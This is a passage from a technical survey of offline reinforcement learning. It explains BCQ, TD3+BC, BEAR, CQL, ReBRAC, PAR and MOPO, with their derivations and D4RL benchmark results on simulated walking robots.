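The Meta-World experiments used 110 trajectories per task, ten from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with added noise. Behavior cloning inserted a peg in 58% of trials, compared with 83 to 92% for ATAC trained on wrong rewards. In the drawer-opening task, however, cloning succeeded in 88% of trials and ATAC with zero reward in only 35%. Li and colleagues had modified the benchmark to end each episode on success, and they note that the original version, in which every episode lasts 500 steps, generally lacks the positive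 bias.

The same theory predicts that a pessimistic agent will behave safely if the data contain only safe states and the agent can stay among them. To test this, Li and colleagues took 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, removed every transition that incurred a safety cost, and trained ATAC on the rest with no other safety measure. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16, compared with seven for the best specialised method on each task. However, on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, its safety cost was about three to six times the limit. Filtering the data is a competitive baseline, but the results fall far short of the near-certain safety that the theorem predicts.

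A high D4RL score on Hopper may therefore come more from staying upright than from maximising reward, and Li and colleagues recommend that researchers also train on wrong rewards to separate the two. They prove that MOPO and MOReL have the property behind the survival instinct, but they tested no model-based algorithm. They also warn that if the data favour undesirable behaviour, such as a social bias in past decisions, relabelling the data with a better reward may not correct it, because the policy still has a strong incentive to stay where the data are.

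## Staying close to the data: BCQ and TD3+BC

The penalties in the previous section require an estimate of how wrong each value might be, and no formula gives that estimate for neural networks. A behaviour constraint does not need it. The constraint is a rule or penalty that keeps the learned policy's actions close to those in the dataset, where the critic has examples to learn from and its values are more likely to be right. Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in the same 2019 paper as the Hopper experiments, restricts the choice of actions outright. TD3+BC, introduced two years later, adds a single term to an ordinary online algorithm.

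### Choosing only among recorded actions

When there are few states and actions, the constraint can be exact. The usual Q-learning target uses the highest value among all actions in the next state. Fujimoto and colleagues replace it with the highest value among the actions that the dataset contains for that state:

r + γ max Q(s′,a′), over those a′ for which (s′,a′) is in the dataset

In the toy version of Hopper, the dataset has no hard push at landing, so the critic's estimate of 4 for that push is never used in a target. The values in flight and in the crouch are correct, and the robot sits down. The rule amounts to an infinite penalty on every state-action pair missing from the dataset and no penalty on the recorded ones.

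Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic and the dataset is coherent, the algorithm with this rule converges to the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs, so from any recorded state it does at least as well as the policy that collected the data. A dataset is coherent if every recorded next state either ends the episode or has a recorded action of its own. Data made up of whole trajectories always meet this condition.

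It can also do better than every trajectory in the dataset. Suppose two recorded trajectories pass through the same state. The first earned 5 before that state and 1 after it, and the second earned 2 before and 6 after. Ignoring discounting, the learned policy can follow the first trajectory to the shared state and the second from there, for a total of 11, while the recordings earned 6 and 8. Researchers call this stitching, and behavioural cloning has no mechanism for it.

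The guarantee needs a deterministic environment, where a single transition shows everything that an action does. The constraint excludes only state-action pairs missing from the dataset, so in a random environment it does not protect against pairs that look good because of a few lucky samples. In the two-armed bandit, both arms are in the data, so the batch-constrained rule picks arm 2 based on its single pull, as the greedy agent did.

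### BCQ step by step

Hopper's states and torques are continuous, so almost no state occurs twice and the exact rule would leave the policy with one action per state at most. BCQ therefore replaces "recorded in this state" with "similar to what the dataset contains in states like this one". To choose an action in state s, it does the following:

1. A generative model G proposes n actions that resemble the recorded ones. Fujimoto and colleagues use n = 10.
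2. A small perturbation network ξ shifts each proposal by at most Φ in each dimension, in the direction that raises its estimated value.
3. The critic scores the shifted actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest score.

As a formula, with a₁ to aₙ drawn from G(s),

π(s) = the action aᵢ + ξ(s,aᵢ,Φ) with the highest Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s,aᵢ,Φ))

The generative model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a recorded state and action into a mean and a spread for a short list of random numbers, z. The decoder reconstructs the action from the state and a sample of z. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the distribution of z close to a standard normal. After training, BCQ draws z at random, and the decoder turns it into a plausible action for the current state. Fujimoto and colleagues clip z to between −0.5 and 0.5,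 which keeps the proposed actions near the most typical recorded behaviour.

BCQ trains two critics, and both learn from the same target:

r + γ maxᵢ [w × (lower of the two estimates) + (1 − w) × (higher of the two)]

where the estimates are for the shifted proposals in the next state s′, and w is 0.75. Suppose the critics value one proposal at 2 and 10 and another at 5 and 5. The first gets 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4, so the second wins with 5, although the first has the higher average. With w = 0.75, the result always equals the average minus a quarter of the gap between the two critics. It is thus a mild form of pessimism, with the disagreement of a two-member ensemble as its measure of uncertainty. The proposals already resemble recorded actions, so a large gap suggests that s′ itself is unfamiliar. Fujimoto and colleagues intend the term to steer the policy towards states that the data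 cover.

The parameters n and Φ determine whether BCQ behaves more like imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the agent takes the single action sampled from the generative model, which is close to behavioural cloning. With very many samples and a Φ that covers the whole action range, the agent can choose any action the critic rates highly, and BCQ approaches Q-learning, including its errors. When Fujimoto and colleagues raised Φ on the expert Hopper data, performance clearly dropped and the value estimates became less stable.

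### How BCQ performed

Fujimoto and colleagues ran BCQ on the three batches on which DDPG had failed, using HalfCheetah and Walker2d as well as Hopper. They added a fourth batch of imperfect demonstrations, with only 100,000 steps, in which an expert acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise. BCQ used the same settings throughout. It was the only algorithm to match or beat the behaviour policy on every batch, and its value estimates stayed stable. Behavioural cloning did better than BCQ on the pure expert data, as expected. On the imperfect demonstrations, cloning and the standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms did poorly, while BCQ far outperformed the noisy demonstrator.

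That last result is the best evidence that BCQ does more than imitate. BCQ also learned the pendulum and two-jointed-arm tasks from random data, which contains no behavior worth imitating.

BCQ's generative model is a weak point. With slightly different settings, the value estimates became unstable on some HalfCheetah runs after 750,000 or more updates. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the generative model had begun to produce actions unlike those in the data. Performance still held up, which they attribute to the parts of the algorithm that resemble behavioral cloning.

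They also tried the more obvious method, measuring uncertainty directly. They trained ensembles of four and ten critics on the expert Hopper data, and trained a policy to choose the actions on which the critics disagreed least. If disagreement had measured uncertainty perfectly, this policy would have copied the expert. The value estimates became stable, but neither ensemble kept the policy to the expert's actions, and both did worse than BCQ. The larger ensemble estimated uncertainty better but took more computation. At least in this test, small ensembles of critics were a poor substitute for a model of the data.

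### TD3+BC: one extra term

BCQ needs four networks, and one of them, the generative model, can itself go wrong. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little one could change an online algorithm and still have it work offline. They started from TD3, a successor to DDPG that uses two critics and takes the lower estimate in its target. TD3 trains its policy to maximise Q(s,π(s)) over the states in the data. TD3+BC instead maximises the average of

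λQ(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

over the recorded pairs (s,a). The second term is the behavioural cloning error, the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, and λ sets how much value counts against it. Fujimoto and Gu see no fundamental reason to prefer one measure of distance over another, so they took the simplest.

The difficulty lies in choosing λ. If actions range from −1 to 1, the squared distance in each dimension is at most 4, but Q can be of any size, depending on the rewards. They therefore set

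λ = α / (average of |Q(s,a)|)

with α = 2.5 for every dataset. If the average |Q| is 250, λ is 0.01. A gain of 10 in estimated value is then worth 0.1, just enough to justify moving about 0.32 away from a recorded action. Multiplying all rewards by ten would leave this trade-off unchanged.

The only other change TD3+BC makes is to normalise each state feature, such as a joint angle, by subtracting its mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. This helped a little on many tasks, whereas removing the cloning term ruined performance on everything except some of the random data. Varying α between 2 and 3 made almost no difference, but scores on some tasks began to fall at α = 1, which gives more weight to imitation, and at α = 4, which gives more weight to the critic.

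Fujimoto and Gu compared TD3+BC with behavioural cloning, CQL and Fisher-BRC, a more elaborate method that first trains a generative model of the recorded behaviour. The scores below are averages over five seeds on D4RL's v0 data. The total covers all three walkers and five kinds of data, including pure expert data.

| Dataset | Cloning | CQL | Fisher-BRC | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 9.5 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
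| Hopper, medium | 30.0 | 44.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 19.7 | 28.6 | 35.6 | 31.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 89.6 | 111.4 | 90.6 | 112.2 |
| Total, 15 datasets | 595.3 | 764.3 | 974.6 | 979.3 |

TD3+BC matched the best earlier method in total score and took 39 minutes to train for a million steps on one graphics card. Fisher-BRC took 2 hours 12 minutes and CQL took 4 hours 11 minutes. The changes to TD3 added less than six seconds to its running time. However, the public CQL code, which Fujimoto and Gu used, scores lower than the original CQL paper reported.

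Simplicity also helps offline because nobody can check a design choice by running the policy. CQL and Fisher-BRC both included changes unrelated to their main ideas, such as different network sizes or, for CQL, an initial period of pure imitation. When Fujimoto and Gu removed these changes, scores on many tasks dropped sharply. Neither paper mentions using separate datasets for tuning, so the changes may work better on D4RL than on a new problem.

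TD3+BC also has clear weaknesses. On HalfCheetah's random data, it scored 10.2 against 32.2 for Fisher-BRC, because it stays close to random actions, which perform poorly. On an even mixture of random and expert Walker2d data, it scored 28.8, while CQL scored 100.3. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze and gets a reward only on arrival. TD3+BC scored 78.6 on the standard dataset for the smallest maze but between 0 and 10.6 on the medium and large ones. On Hopper's medium data, its score fell from 99.5 to 59.3 on the v2 version of the dataset, with the same settings.

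### Matching the distribution or staying within its support

A policy can stay close to the data in two ways. It matches the behaviour policy's distribution if it takes the same actions in the same proportions. It stays within the distribution's support if it takes only actions that the behaviour policy sometimes takes, in any proportions. Suppose the recorded robot pushes too hard in 90% of landings and gently in the other 10%. A policy that matches the distribution also pushes too hard in 90% of landings, while one that stays within the support can always push gently.

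Kumar et al. (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, built their algorithm BEAR on this distinction. It trains several critics, improves the policy according to the lowest estimate, and limits the difference between the policy's actions and recorded ones. It measures this difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar two sets of samples are to each other with how similar the samples within each set are. Although MMD compares distributions rather than their supports, Kumar et al. found that, with small to moderate samples, comparing the policy's actions with the recorded ones gave nearly the same result as comparing them with actions spread evenly over the same support. MMD therefore penalises a change in proportions only weakly.

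BEAR learned from random data and from both poor and good demonstrations, as a support constraint should allow. However, *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the argument for BEAR's use of MMD is mostly empirical. That paper also found BEAR unstable on some narrow datasets, where its value estimates departed from its actual returns.

BCQ comes closer to a support constraint than one might expect from its use of a generative model, because it chooses the best of ten sampled actions. If the generative model matches the data, an action that accounts for 10% of recorded behaviour has about a 65% chance of appearing among the ten samples. For an action that accounts for 1%, the chance is only about 10%, so BCQ will usually miss a good action that is rare in the data.

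The squared distance in TD3+BC matches neither idea exactly. If the recorded agent steered fully left (−1) half the time and fully right (+1) the other half, the average squared distance is 2 for either of those actions but only 1 for going straight ahead (0). The cloning term would then favour going straight, which the recorded agent never did and which could lead into an obstacle it was avoiding.

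### Putting the constraint in the critic

BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC mainly restrict the policy. CQL instead changes the critic. As well as fitting the usual targets, it pushes down the values of actions outside the data and pushes up those of recorded actions. This lowers overestimated values, such as that of the hard push at landing, before the policy can select those actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the resulting estimates are lower bounds on the policy's true value, provided that the policy changes slowly between updates. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), without approximation error, the amount of underestimation measures how far the policy's action distribution departs from the behaviour policy's. CQL's pessimism therefore depends on how often each action was recorded, as well as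 on which actions are missing. The same paper found that CQL's scores on mixtures of random and expert data fell as the share of random data grew.

ReBRAC restricts both parts. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the cloning term of TD3+BC and subtracted a second penalty inside the critic's target:

r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − β₂(a′ − â′)²]

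Here, a′ is the policy's next action and â′ is the recorded next action. An action now loses value if it leads to a state where the policy departs from the data, so the penalty for later departures also affects earlier decisions. The weight β₂ is separate from the weight on the policy's own penalty, whereas earlier methods had usually penalised only the policy or only the critic, or used the same weight for both. ReBRAC also uses deeper networks, layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic, larger batches on the walkers and a discount factor of 0.999 in AntMaze. Tarasov and colleagues retuned TD3+BC for a fair comparison and tested both algorithms on ten new seeds. ReBRAC averaged 81.2 against TD3+BC's 70.3 on 18 walker datasets, and 76.8 against 28.7 on AntMaze. Those averages combine the effects of all the changes, and Tarasov and colleagues call the higher discount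 factor vital in AntMaze, where the reward comes only at the end and would otherwise add little to the value of early actions.

Another way to keep unseen actions out of the target is to stop after one round of improvement. The methods above repeatedly estimate the new policy's value and improve the policy. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, instead estimated the value of the behaviour policy, whose next actions are all in the data, and improved on it once under a constraint. This beat the published results of repeated methods on a large portion of D4RL. They argue that value estimates for a new policy are noisy and that repeated optimisation magnifies the noise. They also suspect that the structure of D4RL's environments and behaviour policies favours the one-step method. In the stitching example, one step might not be enough, since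 the value of switching to the second trajectory depends on what the agent does after the switch.

### The ceiling that imitation imposes

A behaviour constraint costs something even when the critic is perfect. Take a problem with one state and a single continuous action, whose true value is

Q(a) = −(a − a*)²

so that a* is the best action. Let m be the average of the recorded actions. Averaged over the data, the cloning term of TD3+BC equals (a − m)² plus a constant, so the policy maximises

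−λ(a − a*)² − (a − m)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = (λa* + m) / (1 + λ)

which is a weighted average of the best action and the average recorded one. With a* = 0, m = 2 and λ = 1, the policy plays 1. Its value is −1, when 0 was available and the critic knew it. Raising λ to 9 brings the action down to 0.2, but on a real problem it also gives the critic's errors nine times as much influence.

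More data would not help. With a million recorded actions instead of a hundred, m would be more precise, but the policy would still play 1. The penalties in the previous section, by contrast, shrink as the number of samples grows.

The normalisation in TD3+BC does not remove the ceiling and can lower it. If the recorded actions have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the average |Q| over the data is 5, so λ is 2.5/5 = 0.5 and the policy's action is 1.33. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the best action unchanged but raises the average |Q| to 95, which lowers λ to 0.026 and moves the policy's action to 1.95. Dividing by the average |Q| corrects for multiplying the rewards by a constant, but not for adding a constant to them.

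*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this result. At the optimal policy, the value term is flat, because no small change of action improves it. The cloning term still pulls towards the recorded action whenever that action is worse than the best one, so training cannot settle at the optimal policy for any finite λ. The proof assumes a single recorded action in each state. When a state has many, the squared-distance term pulls towards their average, so random noise around a good action does little harm but a consistent bias does a lot. The paper extends the result to imitation terms that penalise the difference between the policy's and the behaviour policy's probabilities, and to terms that clone recorded actions with more weight on the better ones.

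The same paper tested this on a two-dimensional version of the problem above, with the best action at (0, 0) and 10,000 recorded actions centred on (2, 2). All three kinds of imitation term left the policy between the two points, with weighted cloning closest to the best action.

### Replacing the actions to imitate

The paper's proposed remedy, proximal action replacement (PAR), changes the action that the policy has to imitate. It keeps a slowly updated copy of the policy and, from halfway through training, considers that copy's action â as an alternative to the recorded action a. PAR compares the directions from the policy's current action towards â and towards a with the critic's gradient, the direction in which the critic's estimate rises fastest. If the direction towards â matches the gradient better, â becomes the target of the cloning term. In the one-state problem, the policy's own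 actions would gradually replace the recorded actions around 2, and the average that holds the policy back would drift towards 0.

This puts trust back in the critic, whose errors were the reason for imitating in the first place. PAR therefore gives each replacement the weight

exp(−|Q(s,â) − V(s)| / τσ(s))

where V(s) and σ(s) are the mean and the spread of the critic's values for recorded actions, and τ is a setting. With τ = 0.5, a replacement whose value lies one spread from the mean gets a weight of 0.14, and one that lies two spreads away gets 0.02. The weight falls for surprisingly good actions as well as surprisingly bad ones, so PAR gives up some real improvements to avoid false ones. As the formula stands, a low weight also doesn't restore the pull towards the recorded action, which leaves little to hold the policy in place at that state.

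On nine v2 walker datasets, PAR raised the average score of TD3+BC from 75.3 to 87.7. About three-quarters of the gain came from two Hopper datasets, medium (59.3 to 101.8) and medium-replay (60.9 to 101.4). Averaged over four base methods, the gain was largest on medium-replay data, which has the largest share of poor actions, and smallest on medium-expert data, which has the smallest share. SSAR, the strongest base method, improved by only 1.8 points. The weights were essential, since replacing actions without them lowered the average of TD3+BC to 74.3, with the losses on the medium-expert data. Discarding recorded actions that pointed against the critic's gradient, instead of replacing them, gave an average of 78.7.

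These comparisons favour PAR somewhat. The TD3+BC scores are those Fujimoto and Gu published, using one setting for everything, whereas PAR used a different τ for each kind of walker data. TD3+BC's low Hopper scores may also have causes other than the imitation ceiling. When Tarasov and colleagues retuned TD3+BC, including the strength of its cloning term, it still scored only 60.9 on Hopper's medium data. ReBRAC scored 102.0 on that data while imitating the recorded actions throughout, and it averaged 88.5 over the same nine tasks. Something in TD3+BC other than the pull of poor actions, perhaps the quality of its critic, must account for part of the gap.

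### Unstable policies and unrecorded states

An average score can hide a policy that sometimes fails badly. For each trained policy, Fujimoto and Gu compared the worst of ten test episodes with the average. Scores varied little between episodes for TD3 policies trained online, but a great deal for policies from every offline algorithm they tested, including TD3+BC. The average also moved up and down between the last ten evaluations of a training run, so the final score depended partly on when training stopped. Online, one could go back to an earlier version of the policy or train for longer, but offline there is in principle only one evaluation, the deployment itself.

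A TD3+BC policy always takes the same action in the same state, so random action choices cannot explain the variation. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies generalise poorly to states outside the data because they never ran in the environment during training. They did not test this explanation or find a remedy, and they regard the problem as common to offline training.

Their explanation fits a limitation of all the methods in this section: in a state outside the dataset, there is no recorded action to stay close to. The cloning term in TD3+BC compares π(s) with the action recorded in s, and BCQ trains its generative model and critics only on recorded states. Suppose Hopper pushes off a little harder than in any recorded hop, well within the range BCQ allows, and lands leaning further forward than in any recorded landing. The generative model will still propose ten actions, extrapolated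 from more upright landings, and all ten may end in a fall.

The exact rule did not have this problem, because in a deterministic environment with coherent data, recorded actions lead only to recorded states. When the policy can take actions that are merely similar to recorded ones, small differences can add up over hundreds of steps. BCQ's weighted minimum and ReBRAC's penalty in the critic discourage actions whose recorded outcomes look unfamiliar or lead to later departures from the data. Neither can assess a state that only the new policy would reach, since no such state occurs in training. A dynamics model can generate those states, so a method that uses one can penalise them before the policy reaches them.

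## MOPO: subtracting model uncertainty from the reward

A behaviour constraint penalises a policy according to how far it departs from the data, regardless of what it might gain. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, wanted the policy to depart from the data when the likely gain outweighs the risk, because recorded behaviour is often far from optimal and the new task may differ from the one the recorded agent was doing. Their method, model-based offline policy optimization, trains the policy on rollouts in a learned dynamics model and subtracts from each reward a penalty that grows with the model's estimated error. An unfamiliar action is then worth taking if its predicted benefit exceeds the penalty.

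### MBPO: short rollouts from recorded states

MOPO is a small modification of an online algorithm, MBPO. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which alternates between acting in the real environment, retraining an ensemble of dynamics models on all the data recorded so far, and training a SAC policy on rollouts in those models. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts only a few steps. The policy can therefore practise the late stages of a task without needing a rollout from the start of the episode, over which the model's errors would compound.

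The theory behind this choice is less encouraging than the results. Janner and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's real return and its return under rollouts of k model steps. Let ε_m be the model's error on the old policy's data and ε_π the difference between the new policy and the old one, both measured as total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event). Lengthening the rollout from k to k + 1 steps then changes the bound in proportion to

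ε_m + 2ε_π − γᵏε_π

which is never negative, so the bound is tightest at k = 0, with no use of the model at all. Janner and colleagues acknowledge this and blame an assumption in the proof, that the model gets worse in step with every change in the policy. When they measured the error of trained models under changed policies, it grew more slowly, and more slowly still when the models had more training data. If ε′ is the model's error under the new policy, the change becomes proportional to ε′ − γᵏε_π, and longer rollouts help for as long as that is negative. With γ = 0.99 and ε′ half of ε_π, that is about 69 steps. The case for using a model therefore depends on how well it generalises, which one has to measure.

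Yu and colleagues first ran MBPO offline, training the models once on the fixed dataset and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. It averaged a score of 23.5 over 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 4.1 for SAC, which uses no model. They suggest that a model is easier to learn than a critic because every transition includes a next state to train on, even where rewards are rare, and because the model's training targets do not depend on its own estimates. But MBPO relies on new data to correct the model's mistakes, so offline it cannot stop the policy from exploiting them.

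### From model error to a penalised reward

Let η(π) be the return of a policy π in the real environment and η̂(π) its return in the learned model. Assume for now that the model's rewards are correct and that it errs only about next states. With V(s) as the return that π would really earn from state s, the effect of a wrong prediction is

G(s,a) = average V over the predicted next states − average V over the real next states

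A wrong prediction that leads to an equally good state has no effect. The telescoping lemma, which Yu and colleagues adapt from earlier work on online learning, connects these local errors to the total:

η̂(π) − η(π) = γ Ê[G(s,a)]

where Ê is the expected discounted sum over a rollout of π in the learned model.

To prove the lemma, let W_j be the return from following π in the model for the first j steps and in the real environment from then on. W₀ is the real return, and W_j approaches the model's return as j grows. W_j and W_{j+1} differ in a single transition, which is real in W_j and predicted in W_{j+1}. The difference between the two returns is γ^{j+1} times the average G at that step. Summing these differences over all j cancels every intermediate W and gives the lemma.

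The toy version of Hopper with γ = 0.9 is small enough to check. Suppose the model again predicts that a hard push at landing returns the robot to the crouch, when in reality it ends the episode, but this time correctly predicts the reward of 0. The policy that pushes hard at landing earns 1.9 in reality and 7.01 in the model, where it repeats the cycle forever. The model is wrong only at landing, where G is 1.9 − 0 = 1.9. Its rollout reaches landing after 2, 5, 8 and so on steps, for a total of 2.99 discounted visits. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 2.99 × 1.9 = 5.11, which is the difference between the two returns.

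The lemma can also be read as a correction to the reward:

η(π) = Ê[r(s,a) − γG(s,a)] ≥ Ê[r(s,a) − γ|G(s,a)|]

In the toy case, subtracting 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 from the reward for each hard push lowers the policy's return in the model from 7.01 to 1.9, its true value. The robot then sits down instead, which gives 3.

Nobody can compute G offline, because V depends on the real environment. Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, c × d(s,a), where d is a distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state and c reflects how much V can differ between states. They consider two main versions:

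- If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). Then c = r_max/(1 − γ), and d is the total variation distance.
- If V changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two states, then c = L, and d is the Wasserstein distance, which for deterministic transitions is simply how far the predicted state is from the real one.

The second version distinguishes near misses from large errors, but in general nobody can verify L, so Yu and colleagues prefer the first.

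The distance d is unknown too. The theory therefore assumes an error estimator u(s,a) that is at least as large as d for every state and action. With λ = γc, the penalised reward is

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

and every policy's return in the model under this reward, written η̃(π), is a lower bound on its real return. MOPO maximises η̃.

### The guarantee

Theorem 4.4 of the paper concerns the policy π̂ that maximises the penalised return:

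η(π̂) ≥ sup over π of [η(π) − 2λε_u(π)], with ε_u(π) = Ê[u(s,a)]

The proof takes four steps, for any comparison policy π:

1. η(π̂) ≥ η̃(π̂), because the penalised return is a lower bound;
2. η̃(π̂) ≥ η̃(π), because π̂ has the highest penalised return;
3. η̃(π) = η̂(π) − λε_u(π), by the definition of the penalty;
4. η̂(π) ≥ η(π) − λε_u(π), because the lemma limits the gap between model and reality in both directions.

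This is the bandit argument again, with λε_u(π) as the uncertainty about the comparison policy.

The guarantee of Jin and colleagues sums uncertainty along the path that the comparison policy takes in the real environment, whereas ε_u sums it along the path that the policy takes in the learned model. This means ε_u can be estimated without touching the real environment, by running the policy in the model and summing u. The drawback is that good data along the real path may not be enough to keep ε_u small. If an early model error leads the simulated path into unfamiliar states, ε_u can be large even for a policy that would never reach those states in reality.

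Yu and colleagues expect ε_u to be small for the behaviour policy, since the model learned from that policy's data. MOPO should then do at least about as well as the behaviour policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that ε_u is small.

The MOPO paper also describes the theorem as a trade-off. Allowing policies with a larger ε_u adds better policies to the comparison but weakens the guarantee for them. Because the bound holds for every level of ε_u at once, the paper says that MOPO automatically finds the optimal balance between return and risk. This is true of the lower bound, but if u is much larger than the actual error somewhere, MOPO will still reject a good policy that goes there.

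### What the theory would charge

With γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, c is 100 and λ is 99. If the error bound is 0.01, which allows the model to misplace about 1% of the probability, the penalty is 0.99 per step, nearly the whole reward. The theorem's guarantee is also weak at this level. If u averages 0.01 along the comparison policy's path, ε_u is 1 and the bound on the loss is 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. The average would have to be below about 0.005 for the bound to fall below 100.

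Total variation has a further problem in robot simulators. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) points out that the D4RL walkers are deterministic. MOPO's models, however, predict a bell curve over next states, and the total variation distance between a bell curve and a single point is always 1, however close the two are. A valid u would therefore have to be at least 1 everywhere, and the penalty would wipe out every reward, whether the prediction was good or bad. The Wasserstein version avoids this, but its λ depends on the unknown L.

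Yu and colleagues therefore use a rougher estimate. Each network in the ensemble outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every dimension of the next state and for the reward. They combine each network's standard deviations into one number and take the largest across the ensemble as u. The aim is to capture two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment itself, and a network's predicted standard deviation can in theory recover it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and the ensemble is there to reveal it. Yu and colleagues state that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. (Later work tested how well such estimates track the model's real errors, with mixed results.)

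Without a valid u, the theory's value of λ no longer applies either, so λ has to be tuned. Yu and colleagues tried λ = 1 and λ = 5, each with rollouts of one and five steps. For each dataset, they reported the combination with the best final score in the simulator, a score an offline learner could not measure. On two datasets they used other values of λ, 0.5 and 2.

### The algorithm

MOPO trains its models once and then repeats steps 2 to 4 below:

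1. Train seven networks on the dataset, each with four layers of 200 units, and keep the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions.
2. Draw recorded states at random and run the current policy from each for h steps in the model. At every step, pick one of the five networks at random and sample the next state and reward from its prediction.
3. Subtract λu(s,a) from each predicted reward and store the transition.
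4. Update the policy and critic with SAC, on batches of 256 transitions, of which 5% are recorded and 95% simulated.

Including 5% recorded transitions seems to matter little. When Yu and colleagues trained MBPO on simulated transitions alone, its score rose on six of the 12 datasets and fell on the other six.

The theorem assumes complete rollouts and a policy that is optimal in the penalised model. On D4RL, the algorithm stops each rollout after one or five steps and uses the critic to estimate the return from the remaining steps. The short horizon is also a safeguard, because it limits how far a rollout can move from a recorded state.

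The penalty is soft, so a policy can accept a lower reward for a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. MOReL, which other researchers developed at the same time, instead ends the episode when uncertainty passes a threshold.

### Scores on D4RL

The table gives normalised scores on the v0 datasets. For MBPO and MOPO, Yu and colleagues averaged the scores of the final policies from six training runs, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs. The other columns come from the D4RL paper, which reports no measure of spread. BRAC-v, like BEAR, is model-free. It penalises the policy's distance from the behaviour policy when training both the actor and the critic.

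| Dataset | Cloning | BEAR | BRAC-v | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 2.1 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 30.7 ± 3.9 | 35.4 ± 2.5 |
| Hopper, random | 1.6 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 4.5 ± 6.0 | 11.7 ± 0.4 |
| Walker2d, random | 9.8 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 8.6 ± 8.1 | 13.6 ± 2.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.1 | 38.6 | 45.5 | 28.3 ± 22.7 | 42.3 ± 1.6 |
| Hopper, medium | 29.0 | 47.6 | 32.3 | 4.9 ± 3.3 | 28.0 ± 12.4 |
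| Walker2d, medium | 6.6 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 12.7 ± 7.6 | 17.8 ± 19.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 38.4 | 36.2 | 45.9 | 47.3 ± 12.6 | 53.1 ± 2.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.8 | 10.8 | 0.9 | 49.8 ± 30.4 | 67.5 ± 24.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 11.3 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 22.2 ± 12.7 | 39.0 ± 9.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 35.8 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 9.7 ± 9.5 | 63.3 ± 38.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 56.0 ± 34.5 | 23.7 ± 6.0 |
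| Walker2d, medium-expert | 6.4 | 26.0 | 66.6 | 7.6 ± 3.7 | 44.6 ± 12.9 |

MOPO has the highest average score over the 12 datasets, at 36.7, compared with 30.0 for BRAC-v, 26.3 for BEAR, 25.1 for cloning and 23.5 for MBPO. It scores higher than MBPO on 11 of them, so the penalty usually helps. Its clearest gains over the model-free methods are on the medium-replay data, which comes from many successive policies and so gives the model varied states and actions to learn from. On the medium data, which a single policy produced, a model-free method beats MOPO on all three robots. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in this data are too similar for the model to generalise from.

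Some claims in the MOPO paper are stronger than its results table supports. The paper describes MOPO as the strongest method on most of the medium-expert datasets, but MOPO comes first only on HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation of 38.0. The paper also says that even MBPO outperforms model-free methods offline. MBPO does outperform plain SAC, but it beats both BEAR and BRAC-v on only five of the 12 datasets.

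Hopper's medium-expert data are the worst case. Behavioural cloning scores 111.9, MBPO without a penalty 56.0 and MOPO 23.7. Half of this dataset is expert hopping, so MOPO's estimate of the model's error should be low there, and the penalty small. According to Benechehab and colleagues, a Hopper that merely stands up scores about 30, which suggests that MOPO's policies on the medium and medium-expert data hardly hop.

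Benechehab and colleagues offer evidence that the ensemble, more than the penalty, may be to blame. They kept the rest of MOPO but replaced the ensemble with a single model that predicts the dimensions of the next state one at a time, using the ones already predicted. With that model's standard deviation as u, they scored 64.2 on Hopper's medium-expert data and 67.0 on its medium data, compared with 32.1 and 14.1 for their ensemble version. The single model's scores are still well below the expert's 100. They used three seeds and v2 data, and they selected the best policy from each training run by its performance in the real simulator, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table.

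### New tasks from old data

Yu and colleagues built two tasks to test whether MOPO can usefully go beyond the behavior in its dataset. For each task, they trained a SAC agent online for a million steps on a different goal, took its entire replay buffer as the dataset, and recalculated the rewards for the new goal.

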